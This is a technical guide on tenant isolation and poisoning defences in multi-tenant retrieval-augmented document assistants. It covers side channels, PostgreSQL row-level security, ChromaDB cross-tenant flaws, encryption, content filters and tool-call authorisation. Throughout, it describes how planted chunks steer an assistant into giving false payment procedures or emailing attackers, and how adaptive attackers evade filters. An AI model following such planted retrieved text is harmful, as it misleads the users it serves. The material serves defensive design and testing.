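A filter that runs after the database has processed hidden records can also leak information about them, because those records may have affected something the user can observe. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, August 2026) showed that in some widely used databases, these effects are enough to reconstruct hidden records almost completely.

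Espiritu and Cash assume the attacker is an ordinary user who cannot bypass the access rules but can send many queries and knows roughly how the data is organised. In PostgreSQL, which enforced the rules through row-level security, the attacker measured how long each query took. In the text-search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, the attacker could also add documents and check their relevance scores, which depend partly on other users' documents. Both signals can reveal whether any hidden record matches a given condition. Earlier researchers had used such signals to test one guess at a time, whereas Espiritu and Cash tested whole ranges or the beginnings of words and narrowed them down step by step.

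| | PostgreSQL | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data | One million patient records in a test database | Up to 1,000 emails from the Enron collection |
| Recovered | 99.99% of the social security numbers | Every indexed word and every sequence of up to four words |
| Time | 2.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Queries | 40 million | 32 million, sent in batches |

After recovering the values in each column, they reassembled 100,000 complete patient rows in a little over an hour. They also rebuilt long passages of readable text from the word sequences of ten emails.

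The conditions favoured the attacker, because the PostgreSQL data fitted in memory, the email collection didn't change during the attack, and nothing limited the number of queries. How the access rule found the user's group also made a large difference to accuracy. When it looked the group up in a second table, one measurement per query type was enough for nearly perfect answers. When it read the group from a session setting, as Kumar's example policy does, one measurement gave the right answer 73 percent of the time and eight gave it 96 percent, on a server with no other load.

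Most customers of a document assistant can't send queries like these, because they can only type questions into a box. Espiritu and Cash regard direct access to the database as the strongest case and leave open how much an attacker could recover through a restricted application. They didn't test vector search, but post-filtered vector search can also leak information through the length of its result list. If A has plenty of chunks on a subject, asks for five from a pool of 20 and gets three, A learns that the other 17 chunks in the pool belong to other tenants. That reveals none of their text, but it would help A judge how many chunks it needs to push theirs out of the pool.

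Espiritu and Cash propose two changes for PostgreSQL. The provider rebuilds each index to sort first by tenant, and rewrites the access rule so that PostgreSQL can use that order. A query then never reads another tenant's rows. In their test, the attacker's answers were no better than chance with both changes, but the attack still worked perfectly with either one alone. The fix suits simple rules such as "same clinic" but not every complicated one, and it doesn't obviously carry over to a similarity graph, which has no sort order.

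For the text-search systems, Espiritu and Cash suggest computing scores only from documents the user may see, and completing partial words only with terms from those documents. They informed all three projects in January 2026. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, rated the problem low priority, and the other two acknowledged the report. The only remedy Espiritu and Cash describe as closing the channel entirely is a physically separate index for each tenant, which costs more because there are many indexes to run.

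## Separating tenants in the database itself

If a programmer forgets to limit a query to one tenant, a database that doesn't enforce tenant separation will search everyone's chunks. Providers can guard against this by having the database block access to other tenants' text, or by encrypting the data so that a query for one tenant can't read another's text. The table lists four ways to do so, roughly in order of how strong they appear in theory.

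| Option | Who enforces the boundary | Does it cover writes? | Routes to poisoning it closes | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level security in a shared table | The database, for every account its rules bind | Yes, if the rules check the label on new rows | Missing filter; label forged in a request | Rules for every table, and care with connections | Many small tenants |
| A namespace or collection for each tenant | Often only the application, which picks the name | Only if the database checks who is writing | Missing filter | Little | Low-risk data, or as an extra layer |
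| A separate index or database for each tenant | The database, if each tenant has its own login; otherwise the application | Yes, with separate logins | Missing filter; with separate logins, most misplaced writes too | Upkeep that grows with the number of tenants | Large or regulated customers |
| An encryption key for each tenant | Whoever releases the keys | Partly: it can expose foreign text but not prevent deletion | Missing filter and misplaced chunks, if decryption rejects foreign text | Key management | Customers who don't want the provider to read their data |

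This order is a better guide to keeping tenants' data secret than to preventing poisoning. A namespace can be the weakest of the four if the database doesn't check who is writing to it, even though it seems to separate tenants more firmly than a shared table does. None of the four prevents poisoning through a shared cache, because the cache is outside the database.

### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

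Under row-level security, the database stores a rule for a table and applies it to every query on that table, whatever the application sends. Suppose the vendor of the document assistant keeps all chunks in one PostgreSQL table, with pgvector for the similarity search. B is tenant 207, A is tenant 118, and the application connects through an account called "assistant". The vendor could set up these rules:

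```sql
CREATE FUNCTION session_tenant() RETURNS integer
  LANGUAGE sql STABLE
  RETURN NULLIF(current_setting('app.tenant_id', true), '')::integer;

ALTER TABLE chunks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE chunks FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_own ON chunks FOR SELECT TO assistant
  USING (tenant_id = session_tenant());

CREATE POLICY insert_own ON chunks FOR INSERT TO assistant
  WITH CHECK (tenant_id = session_tenant());

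CREATE POLICY update_own ON chunks FOR UPDATE TO assistant
  USING (tenant_id = session_tenant())
  WITH CHECK (tenant_id = session_tenant());

CREATE POLICY delete_own ON chunks FOR DELETE TO assistant
  USING (tenant_id = session_tenant());
```

The function reads a setting that holds the current tenant's number. USING decides which existing rows a command can see, and WITH CHECK decides which new or changed rows the database will accept. When B's clerk asks a question, the application runs:

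```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.tenant_id', '207', true);
SELECT body FROM chunks
  ORDER BY embedding <=> :question_embedding LIMIT 5;
COMMIT;
```

The search contains no tenant condition, yet it returns only rows labelled 207. If the application never sets the tenant number, the function returns an empty value, which matches no row's label, so the search finds no rows.

For poisoning, the check on writes matters as much as the read rule. If A's session is set to 118 and A tries to store a chunk labelled 207, PostgreSQL rejects the row with an error. A also can't store the chunk under 118 and relabel it later, because the update rule tests the row again after the change. But the database only compares the label with the session setting, so the setting has to come from the verified login. If the upload code takes both from a tenant field in A's request, A can put 207 in that field and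 the database will accept the forged chunk.

Help pages shared by all customers create another risk. A vendor might write a single rule for all commands that admits rows belonging to the current tenant or to tenant 0, the "shared" tenant. If the rule has no WITH CHECK clause, PostgreSQL also applies the USING condition to writes, so any customer can add a chunk to the shared pages. To prevent this, the vendor should admit tenant 0 only in a separate rule for reads.

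#### Connection pools

Opening a database connection is slow, so most applications keep a pool of open connections and reuse them for successive requests. Any value a request sets for the whole connection remains set for the next request. If a request from A leaves the value at 118 and the code handling the clerk's question doesn't set it to 207, the clerk's search returns only A's chunks.

Uploads can go wrong in the same way. A's upload might run on a connection still set to 207. If the row's label comes from A's login, it is 118, which conflicts with the setting, so the database refuses the row. If the label defaults to the connection's setting, the database labels A's text 207 and accepts it.

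The "true" at the end of the set_config call prevents this by limiting the setting to one transaction. The search has to run in the same transaction, or it will find nothing. A pool can also reset each connection when a request returns it, which protects against old code that still sets the number for the whole connection.

Baig and colleagues, whose hotel system was an earlier example, avoided the problem by opening a new connection for every request. They had assumed this would add negligible time, but it added 638 milliseconds per request, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Their connection ran through a VPN, so the delay would be much shorter for a database next to its application. They now favour a connection pool that resets the tenant each time, but haven't built one because a faulty reset would let one tenant silently read another's data.

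#### Accounts that escape the rules

PostgreSQL never applies row-level security to superusers or to accounts with the BYPASSRLS privilege. It also exempts the table's owner unless the vendor adds the FORCE line shown above. A common mistake is to omit that line and let the application connect as the account that created the tables, so the rules have no effect.

The jobs that import documents and recompute embeddings also write the labels, and they often run under powerful accounts. A provider can give the import job an ordinary account and have it set the tenant for each document. Views are another gap because PostgreSQL by default applies the rules for the view's owner, not the user querying it. From version 15, the "security_invoker" option makes PostgreSQL apply the querying user's rules instead.

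Row-level security also gives limited protection against the filter injection described earlier. An extra "or" in the search conditions can't add other tenants' rows to the results, because the database also applies its own rule. But an attacker who can run whole commands through the application's account can set the tenant number to 207. Microsoft's SQL Server can lock the setting for the life of a connection, but an ordinary PostgreSQL setting like this one can't be locked this way.

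### Evidence for enforcement in the database

Budigi and Sirigiri's *Beyond Similarity Search* compares two ways of storing 50,000 documents for 20 tenants. One imitates a common setup in which a vector database holds the embeddings, a separate database holds the metadata, and the application merges the results. The other keeps everything in one table. The split setup leaked another tenant's data in two of 1,000 queries, and the single table leaked none. Budigi and Sirigiri attribute the difference to filtering inside the database engine, where "no application-layer filter can be forgotten".

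The test doesn't establish that much. The filter bugs behind the two leaks were simulated, so 0.2 percent isn't an estimate of how often real filters fail. Both arrangements ran on PostgreSQL, with two tables standing in for the separate systems. The query printed in the paper puts the tenant condition in an ordinary WHERE clause, which the application writes and a programmer could forget. The paper mentions row-level security but shows no rule for it.

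The results on speed and upkeep are more useful. A search by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds in the single table and 1.77 in the split arrangement, and the single table cut the code for keeping the data in sync from about 1,800 lines to 120. Both results favor keeping the label and the embedding together, where a provider can also add row-level security. The test measured only what queries returned, so it provides no evidence about writes.

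#### Two designs for the hotel system

Baig and colleagues describe what happens when code gets around the filter. Their system uses MySQL, which has no row-level security, so they built a substitute from views. Each view shows only the rows of the session's tenants, and the application's account can read the views but not the underlying tables. The alternative is the single query module described earlier, which adds the tenant condition inside the application.

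| | Views in the database | Query module in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten tenant condition | Impossible through a view | The program stops with an error |
| Code that avoids the normal path | The database refuses the query | The code can read every tenant |
| Change to the database | A view for each table, plus new accounts | None |
| Where the team ran it | A local copy with the production schema | Production |

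The production system runs the weaker design because changing the live database required approval the team didn't have. On the local copy, the database refused a direct query to an underlying table, as intended. The paper's 373 trials with AI agents tested whether a model could name another hotel, so they don't compare the two designs.

The stronger design may also be faster. For a user with access to 10 hotels, the module's query took a median of 1.1 seconds. At 15 hotels it took 10 seconds, because MySQL switched from the index on the tenant column to a worse one. The kind of query the views would run took 0.9 seconds for 10 hotels and 1.5 for 20, with no jump in between. Baig and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the lack of a combined index on the tenant and deletion columns, but they had read-only access to the live data, so they couldn't add the index to check.

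How the views express the tenant condition also affects query speed. One way of testing whether a row belonged to any of three permitted hotels took 5.8 seconds, while another that gave identical results took 0.1 seconds. The faster version needed an index on the tenant column, which about a fifth of the tables lacked. These figures are specific to MySQL, but a provider on any database should check how the tenant condition runs for a user who belongs to several tenants, such as the accountant who works for both A and B.

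The design's security goal covers only the rows a session can read. Its views would keep a correctly labelled chunk from tenant A out of tenant B's answers, but the design doesn't address who may write the label.

### Namespaces and collections

Some databases call partitions namespaces or collections. A search usually has to name one, so omitting the name causes an error or an empty result, whereas omitting a filter would expose the whole store. But naming a partition doesn't restrict access to it. If the application has one login for the whole store, the database will search or write to whichever partition the application names.

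ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, has tenants built in. Each tenant contains databases, which contain collections of chunks. On 12 June 2026 the security company HiddenLayer published details of four flaws that let a logged-in user cross from one tenant to another.

| Flaw | What ChromaDB fails to check | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45830 | The tenant, when a request gives a collection's ID | Python, from 0.4.17 |
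| CVE-2026-8828 | The same, in a different codebase | Rust, from 1.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-45831 | Which tenant a user's permission applies to | From 0.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-45832 | Anything about the tenant, on older routes | Python, from 0.5.0 |

HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that Chroma's Python code drops the tenant condition whenever a request supplies a collection's ID. (IDOR, or insecure direct object reference, means that a system trusts an ID from the caller without checking the caller's right to it.) According to a comment in the code, no tenant filter is needed because an ID already identifies one collection. The ID is enough to find the collection, but it doesn't show that the caller may use it. Adding, reading, searching, updating and deleting all go through this lookup. A companion HiddenLayer advisory of the same name reports the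 fault in the Rust code too, including the part that it says Chroma's hosted service uses.

The permission system had a similar gap. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) describes ChromaDB's only built-in role check, which records which actions each user may take but not on which tenants, databases or collections. The check receives their names but doesn't use them, so someone with permission to write to one tenant can write to every tenant.

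A provider that replaces that check with a correct one could still be exposed. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) reports that the older version of ChromaDB's web API passes an empty tenant to whatever check the provider has installed, so the check has nothing to compare. Providers can't switch off the older version's routes.

#### What write access allows

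If A can write to B's collection, A can plant the procedure there even if B's filter works. The clerk's search correctly goes to B's collection and finds the procedure among B's own chunks. A later filter on tenant labels wouldn't remove it, because A writes the metadata along with the text and can set the label to 207.

A could also overwrite or delete b1, B's genuine procedure. A signed tag like the one described earlier would expose the added or altered chunk, but not the deletion of b1.

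The attacker needs a login to ChromaDB and, for the lookup flaws, the ID of B's collection. Customers of a document assistant normally log in to the assistant and never connect to the database. A would therefore need the provider to grant direct access, or an application that takes a collection ID from A's request and relies on ChromaDB to check who owns it. The second is an easy mistake to make when the database has a tenant feature.

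Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* rates the effect of the old-routes flaw on both confidentiality and integrity as high. Red Hat's AI products include an affected version of ChromaDB but don't run its server by default. The company advises letting only trusted clients connect. This restriction stops A from contacting the database directly, but it doesn't help if the trusted client is the application that forwards A's collection ID.

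#### Whether fixes exist

HiddenLayer first reported the problems to Chroma on 17 February 2026, tried several other channels, and published without having received a reply. There is still no sign of a fixed release. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), last changed on 28 October, lists no fixed version. It gives 1.5.9 as the last affected version, but this doesn't mean the next one is safe, because 1.5.9 is also the current release on Chroma's Python Package Index page and is older than the advisories.

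A vulnerability record can lag behind the code, and Chroma can repair its hosted service without publishing a new package. Anyone who relies on ChromaDB's tenants should therefore test the installed version by trying to write to one tenant's collection with another tenant's login. Where strict separation is critical, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45831* suggests running ChromaDB with a single tenant until a fix for the role check is available.

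### A separate index or database for each tenant

If B's chunks have their own index, a search run without a filter can return only B's text. Other tenants' chunks also can't crowd out B's or affect the response times that Espiritu and Cash measured.

The remaining weak point is the code that chooses the index. An application with one login for 500 databases can open any of them, and a routing mistake could send tenant A's upload to tenant B's database. With a separate login for each tenant, the database rejects that write unless the application also picks the wrong login. The application should therefore choose the login based on the verified session.

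Storing the tenant label on every chunk is still worthwhile, even though every label in B's index should be the same. If A's upload ends up in B's index by mistake with the label 118, a simple check of the labels can find it.

The main drawback of separate databases is upkeep. If a change to the table layout has an independent 99.9 percent chance of succeeding in each of 500 databases, the chance that at least one fails is about 39 percent, so the vendor needs software that detects failures and retries. The vendor must also back up and monitor each database, and repeat any change of embedding model in every one. Many vendors could reasonably give separate databases to their largest or most sensitive customers and use row-level security for the rest.

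### Encryption keys for each tenant

Encryption mainly protects secrecy. It may also stop poisoning, depending on which data it covers, whether decryption detects text from another tenant, and how the software chooses the key.

Suppose the upload service encrypts A's text with A's key, and the clerk's session can use only B's key. If a missing filter lets A's chunk into the results, the session can't read it. With authenticated encryption, which detects text encrypted under another key or altered afterwards, decryption fails and the software can discard the chunk. This protects integrity even when the filter fails. If the embeddings are unencrypted, though, A's chunk can still displace one of B's from the top results.

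The problem of the forged label returns if the service chooses the key according to the collection that receives the upload. The service then encrypts a chunk that A sends to B's collection with B's key, and the clerk's session can decrypt it. Taking the key from the uploader's login avoids this, but an attacker with write access can still delete B's chunks or restore an old version that B's key decrypts.

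Cyborg's *Tenant Isolation Keeps Breaking in Vector Databases* (2026), published the day after the ChromaDB advisories, argues that tenants need "a cryptographic boundary, not a conditional check". Cyborg is a security company that sells a competing database. It says that its database contains only encrypted data and that each customer's keys stay in the customer's own key service. If that is right, a flaw like ChromaDB's would have shown A unreadable text. That would keep B's data secret, but it doesn't establish that a planted chunk would fail to decrypt for B.

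Some products use similar names for weaker protection. Chroma's *Changelog* lists customer-managed encryption keys from December 2025. In many services with this feature, the customer controls the key, but the server uses it to decrypt data for any request it accepts. This protects data on a stolen disk and lets a customer withdraw access, but it doesn't protect the data if the server accepts the wrong tenant's request. A buyer should ask which requests cause the server to use B's key, and whether A's upload could be one of them.

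### Geometric access control

Geometric access control builds the separation into the embeddings. A trusted server applies a secret transformation, such as a rotation, to each document's embedding. Each tenant has its own transformation, which the server also applies to that tenant's queries. Rotating two embeddings the same way leaves their similarity unchanged, so B's queries still match B's chunks. A's chunks no longer look similar to B's queries because they were rotated differently.

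Another version appends a marker to every embedding, a block of numbers that is the same throughout one tenant and at right angles to every other tenant's block. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, work out how long the marker must be. Let the original embeddings have length 1 and the marker length M. Before rescaling, which doesn't change the order, the similarities satisfy:

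same tenant: similarity ≥ M² − 1

different tenant: similarity ≤ 1

For B's queries, all of B's chunks therefore rank above all of A's if M² − 1 > 1, or M² > 2. Rotations without a marker don't guarantee this, but random rotations bring the similarity between tenants close to zero, typically within about 0.05 for 384-dimensional embeddings.

Their tests used 3,600 medical documents under nine access policies, which correspond to tenants here. Without protection, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86 percent of the returned chunks were forbidden. With any of the three published methods they tested, or a combination of two, no query returned a forbidden chunk.

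Guaranteeing that a tenant's own chunks rank first doesn't keep other tenants' chunks out of the results. If tenant B has three chunks and the search asks for five, the last two results come from other tenants unless the software also sets a minimum similarity or checks the labels. The experiment couldn't expose this problem because each policy had 400 documents and the searches returned ten.

One method also failed when the researchers moved a setting designed for one measure of distance to a database that used another. Recall fell to 0.02, meaning the searches returned almost none of the right documents. A security test would miss this failure because the searches still returned no forbidden documents.

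Secrecy was much weaker. An attacker who had 200 to 400 original embeddings and their transformed versions could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80 percent of the original search results. To forge queries that worked under another policy, the attacker needed 200 to 1,800 such pairs. An ordinary customer wouldn't have these pairs for B, so Nouyep and colleagues assume that the attacker gets them by colluding with the company that runs the database. Even without any pairs, that company could sort the stored embeddings by policy almost perfectly with a standard clustering method.

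The paper excludes malicious documents and tampering with the index, so it provides no direct evidence about poisoning. If tenant A uploads through the trusted server under its own label, the geometry should make the planted chunk rank below B's chunks. If the label is forged as B's, the server applies B's transformation and places the chunk among B's. An attacker who has learned B's transformation and can write to the index could probably do the same without the server, since documents and queries use nearly the same transformation.

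Nouyep and colleagues suggest stopping forged queries by having a trusted server authenticate each transformed query before it reaches the database. A provider worried about poisoning would need the same check on every embedding that enters the index.

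## Limiting the harm when another tenant's document is retrieved

If the separation between tenants fails, B's search can return A's planted procedure for handling changed bank details. The provider can still limit the damage by holding back new uploads, rechecking who owns each chunk, filtering out suspicious text, and restricting what anyone can do based on an answer.

### Holding new uploads back

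The simplest precaution is to keep every upload out of search until the system has checked it. Customers then have to wait before they can ask about a new document. Xu and colleagues designed Bounded Provisional Visibility for services that can't accept the wait. It works as follows:

1. The system makes a new chunk searchable at once, marks it "provisional" and sets a deadline.
2. Verifiers check the chunk's source and its content. If both pass, the chunk becomes "trusted".
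3. If the deadline arrives first, a separate scheduler hides the chunk.
4. A hidden chunk that passes later becomes trusted directly. It never gets a second provisional period.

The protocol therefore limits how long unchecked text stays searchable:

unchecked exposure ≤ deadline + time the search takes to obey the "hide" command

The scheduler needs its own queue, because hide commands waiting behind verification jobs are delayed whenever verification falls behind. In a simulation with a 50-fold backlog, exposure lasted about as long as the deadline when the scheduler had its own queue, and about 50 times as long when it didn't.

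Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 600 newsgroup posts with a slow verifier and a one-second deadline. The median number of poisoned retrievals was 49 with no checks, 34 with background checks but no deadline, and 7 with the deadline. When uploads stayed hidden until checked, the median was zero, but clean uploads took 6.3 seconds to appear. With the deadline, the six clean uploads appeared within three milliseconds but disappeared when the deadline passed. Five returned after a median gap of 5.3 seconds.

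For a document assistant, full quarantine looks like the better choice. Few customers would mind waiting six seconds for a new handbook, but a handbook that appears, disappears and returns would confuse many of them.

A short deadline also does little against a planted procedure that passes the check and then stays in the store for months. The detector in these tests caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages built with the method it was designed to detect, but only 4 of 64 built with a variant. It also wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean items. At that rate, it would hide about 400 of B's 2,000 chunks. When the researchers replayed its decisions, all 38 poisoned items it had passed were still searchable at the end.

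The waiting period is more useful for checking ownership, which has a definite answer. The audit described earlier, which compares labels with upload sessions, can run during this period and stop a mismatched chunk before any search returns it.

### Rechecking ownership before the prompt

The provider can check ownership again after the search, just before it builds the prompt. In Xu and colleagues' design, a small control store outside the vector database records each item's status, and the query service consults that store after retrieval. For the ownership check, the same kind of store could record each chunk's ID, the tenant that uploaded it and a fingerprint of its text.

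Suppose the filter fails and the search for B's clerk returns a1. The register lists a1 under tenant 118, the clerk belongs to 207, and the software discards the chunk. Whether this adds anything to a second look at the chunk's own label depends on what went wrong:

| Fault | Recheck of the chunk's label | Recheck of the register |
|---|---|---|
| B's query had no filter | Stops a1 | Stops a1 |
| Someone changed a1's label in the index to 207 | Admits a1 | Stops a1 |
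| A wrote a1 directly into B's index, labelled 207 | Admits a1 | Stops a1, if the software refuses unregistered chunks |
| The upload service believed A's claim to be 207 and wrote that number in both places | Admits a1 | Admits a1 |
| A migration rebuilt the register from forged labels | Admits a1 | Admits a1 |

In the last two cases, the register is only a copy of the forged label. To be independent, it must get the tenant number from a service that itself verifies the uploader's login, and no later job may refill it from the index.

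The fingerprint is included because an attacker could overwrite the text of b1, B's genuine procedure, but keep its ID, and a lookup by ID alone would miss the change.

The recheck should back up the search filter, not replace it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates filtering after retrieval as insufficient alone for regulated data, because the store has already returned the forbidden chunk and only that filter can keep it from the model. Using both checks also helps the provider detect faults. If the search filter works, the recheck should have almost nothing to reject, so a rejection usually means that something upstream is broken.

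### Detecting or outweighing planted text

Content defences are meant to recognise poison from its text or to collect enough other evidence to outweigh it. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) presents two filters that run between the search and the model. Both rely on the fact that a planted text has to match the question and also push an answer, so it tends to contain many words from the question and the answer.

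FilterRAG, the simpler filter, gives a small language model the question and one retrieved text, and gets a draft answer. It then computes

density = occurrences of words similar to the question or draft answer ÷ number of different words in the text

and discards the text if the density is 0.2 or more. For example, a planted text with 40 different words and 14 such occurrences scores 0.35 and is out. A longer, looser passage with 60 different words and 9 occurrences scores 0.15 and stays.

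ML-FilterRAG replaces the fixed threshold with a trained classifier. The classifier uses the density, the raw count of matching words, the probability that the small model assigned to its draft answer, and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model.

The researchers tested both filters against PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from each of three collections. These are the results with GPT-4o, with accuracy first and attack success second:

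| Questions | No poison, no filter | Poison, no filter | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91% / 9% | 0% / 93% | 82% / 9% | 90% / 9% |
| MS MARCO | 87% / 5% | 13% / 83% | 84% / 8% | 83% / 8% |
| Natural Questions | 83% / 2% | 12% / 86% | 77% / 3% | 80% / 3% |

An attack counts as successful if the answer contains the attacker's text, which happens on 9 percent of HotpotQA questions even without poisoned documents. The filters therefore removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

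FilterRAG's accuracy suffered more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The conclusion describes the gap from an unpoisoned system as "merely up to 0.2%", but 0.2 points is the smallest gap in the results. When LLaMA-3 generated the answers, the gap on MS MARCO was 16 points. The results are also sensitive to the threshold. With GPT-4 on the same questions, lowering it to 0.1 cut accuracy from 84 to 62 percent, and raising it to 0.3 increased attack success from 9 to 20 percent.

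Each test gave the filter two planted texts and two clean ones. Most of B's searches would return no planted text, and the experiment doesn't show how many good chunks the filter would discard in those searches. It might discard some, because a well-written procedure such as b1 repeats the terms of the question and answers it directly, which is the pattern FilterRAG looks for.

#### Attackers who know the defence

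The filters were tested only against PoisonedRAG, not against attackers who had adapted to them. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such adaptation can matter. Its defence screens documents at upload, reranks the retrieved ones by trust, and compares the answers of three models from different vendors. Against the original PoisonedRAG texts, it cut attack success on Natural Questions from 79 to 1 percent.

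The attacker then gave the document a plausible title instead of copying the question into it. All 500 test documents got past the upload screen, and the other two layers did not reduce attack success, which was 62 percent with the full defence and 56 percent with none. The three models often agreed, but they had all received the same poisoned passages, so the extra layers weren't independent.

Hybrid search stopped Thornton's attacks only until he adapted them to it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, these caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none of the 96 that used five, because the planted passages then filled the results and no longer stood out.

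Dahal and Xiong also found that a defence can cause wrong answers. They adapted a published filter, TrustRAG, reviewed its effect on HotpotQA by hand, and found that it had prevented 16 attacks and introduced 6 new ones. Instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim from 35 to 61 percent. A provider should test such an instruction before adding it.

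#### Cross-checking with a second search

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows its first search with further searches, so it doesn't depend on catching the poison the first time. It discards retrieved documents that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question, then answers the question separately from each remaining document. It uses each candidate answer to search the store again, leaving out documents it has already used. A model removes unsupported claims from the new documents, and the final answer combines what remains with the model's own knowledge.

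In the hardest test, five planted documents per question came from a mix of three attack methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, ShieldRAG cut attack success from 88 to 14 percent on HotpotQA, from 64 to 5 on Natural Questions, and from 66 to 10 on MS MARCO. When the attacker knew the word-overlap limits and could rewrite documents up to ten times per question, attack success on HotpotQA rose only from 20 to 27 percent. That attacker couldn't see the final answers or plant documents aimed at the second search.

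The defence needs about nine model calls per question and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as ordinary RAG. It raised Llama's accuracy on clean questions from Natural Questions from 79 to 87 percent, but lowered Mistral-Nemo's from 79 to 70 percent with a different retriever.

These results probably overstate how well ShieldRAG would protect B. GPT-4o answered 82 to 94 percent of the test questions correctly without any documents, so its built-in knowledge was a strong check on the planted claims. No model would have that kind of knowledge about B's payment procedure. The second search also uses the same store, and at the highest level of poisoning it returned planted text for 58 percent of the Natural Questions items.

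If b1 from B's handbook is the only chunk that states the procedure, the final answer also might not draw on it at all, because the first search uses it and the second leaves it out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough clean evidence in the store. An encyclopedia often repeats a fact in several articles, but a company may write down a rule only once.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages so that poisoned ones can shift the combined meaning only up to a proven limit. This is a stronger guarantee than a detection rate, although a small shift could still change a telephone number.

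### Limiting what an answer can do

If planted text gets past all of these defenses, the harm depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes answers can mislead the clerk, but one that can also send email or edit supplier records could act on the planted text before anyone has read it.

#### Showing the source

The assistant should show which documents an answer came from, with the owner and upload date taken from the register. The chunk's own title is unreliable, since A could call its document "B finance handbook". A link should open the document under the clerk's permissions. If the clerk clicks it and gets "access denied", they have a reason to report a problem.

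We don't know how many clerks would click, because the poisoning experiments end with the model's answer. The display also has to respect permissions. Otherwise, it could show an excerpt from another customer's document as a source, which would add a data leak to the poisoning.

#### Keeping retrieved text from triggering actions

Because a model may follow instructions in retrieved text, it is safest to give a question-answering assistant no tools that change anything. If it needs such tools, ordinary software should decide whether each call may run. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorisation checks belong outside the language model, as in Arceo and Narsing's server-side loop.

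*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a stricter version. For each tool call, a controller uses its own records to identify the session's owner, the operation, the resource it touches and the purpose the user approved. If no earlier accepted step supports the call, the controller blocks it before it reaches the tool. Reading email, drafting a message and contacting an outsider each need separate authorisation.

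Suppose B's clerk asks only what the procedure is, and a1 contains an instruction to email a "verification desk". The clerk authorised only an answer, so the controller should refuse to send anything. If the clerk instead asks the assistant to update the supplier's account following the company's procedure, the update is authorised, but the planted text can still determine how the assistant makes it, so the details may be wrong.

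#### Confirming consequential steps

Before changing bank details, the software should therefore ask a person to confirm. A "Proceed?" prompt is weak protection, because the clerk has just read the planted procedure and believes it. The confirmation should show the old and new account numbers side by side, and a second employee should approve the change after calling the supplier. The telephone number must come from the supplier record, not from the assistant's answer.

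This last rule matters most when the assistant has no tools. The clerk can follow a1 by hand, calling the attacker's number and typing the new account into the payment system, and controls on tool calls won't detect it. A check in the payment system works wherever the bad advice came from. Asking people to confirm every trivial step would teach them to approve without reading, so the provider should require confirmation only for payments, deletions, changes to access rights and messages to outsiders.

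### Why content checks cannot replace tenant separation

Even a good content filter doesn't make the tenant boundary less important, because it checks only the text. The text doesn't establish whose document it is, and a procedure that is correct at one company can be wrong at another.

Attackers can also make false text look ordinary. In the attack described by *ToxicRAG* (2026), a single document gives a coherent account of why the accepted answer changed, supported by several supposedly independent authorities. According to *Cordon-MAS* (2026), the assumption that a system can detect and remove poison is fragile when attackers optimise their text to evade detection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from 135 studies, and adds that few defences were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. Of the 64 attacks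 it classifies, 42 begin by tampering with the document store, but only 4 of the 56 defences act there.

Retrieving another tenant's document is a breach even if the document is harmless. If the search gives B's clerk another customer's holiday calendar, the calendar contains nothing for a poisoning filter to catch, but it has still reached the wrong company. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction about measurements, since a system can reduce attack success to zero and still quote its private sources verbatim to every user.

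Even perfect separation between tenants does not stop poison that comes from inside B. A dishonest employee can upload a false procedure, or an honest one can upload a forged PDF that arrived by email. In both cases, the label and the register correctly show 207. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a defence based only on provenance was no better than no defence against an insider with valid signing credentials.

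Content checks are more useful here, since checking ownership doesn't separate the good document from the bad one. B can also control who can publish each kind of document. If only the finance manager can release payment procedures, and the assistant answers questions about payments only from released documents, then an ordinary employee's upload can't change the answer. Someone using the finance manager's account still could, which is another reason to keep the telephone call to the supplier.

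## Testing the separation and cleaning up after a failure

A test that signs in as one customer and asks for that customer's own documents will pass even if the search ignores tenants. According to AI in Testing Daily's *Dual-Tenant Verification and 404 Anti-Enumeration Oracles in AI-Generated APIs* (2026), tests written by AI coding assistants often have this flaw, because the same invented user creates each record and reads it back. To find a broken boundary, a test needs accounts from two customers, one to plant a document and the other to ask about it.

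### The two-tenant test

In this test, A and B are accounts the tester controls, each with its own login. The tester uploads a page from B saying that visitor parking permits at Quillmoor House, an invented building, are grey. The tester then uploads a page from A that says the permits are lilac and includes a random reference code that appears nowhere else. Finally, the tester signs in as B and asks what colour the permits are.

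The code shows whether A's page reached B, and the colour shows whether the page changed the answer, even if the model rewords the text. The subject should be one that no real customer would have a reason to ask about, because a broken filter could return the page to them too. If the tester can choose the tenant numbers, B could be 20 and A 201, which would expose a prefix error like LangGraph's.

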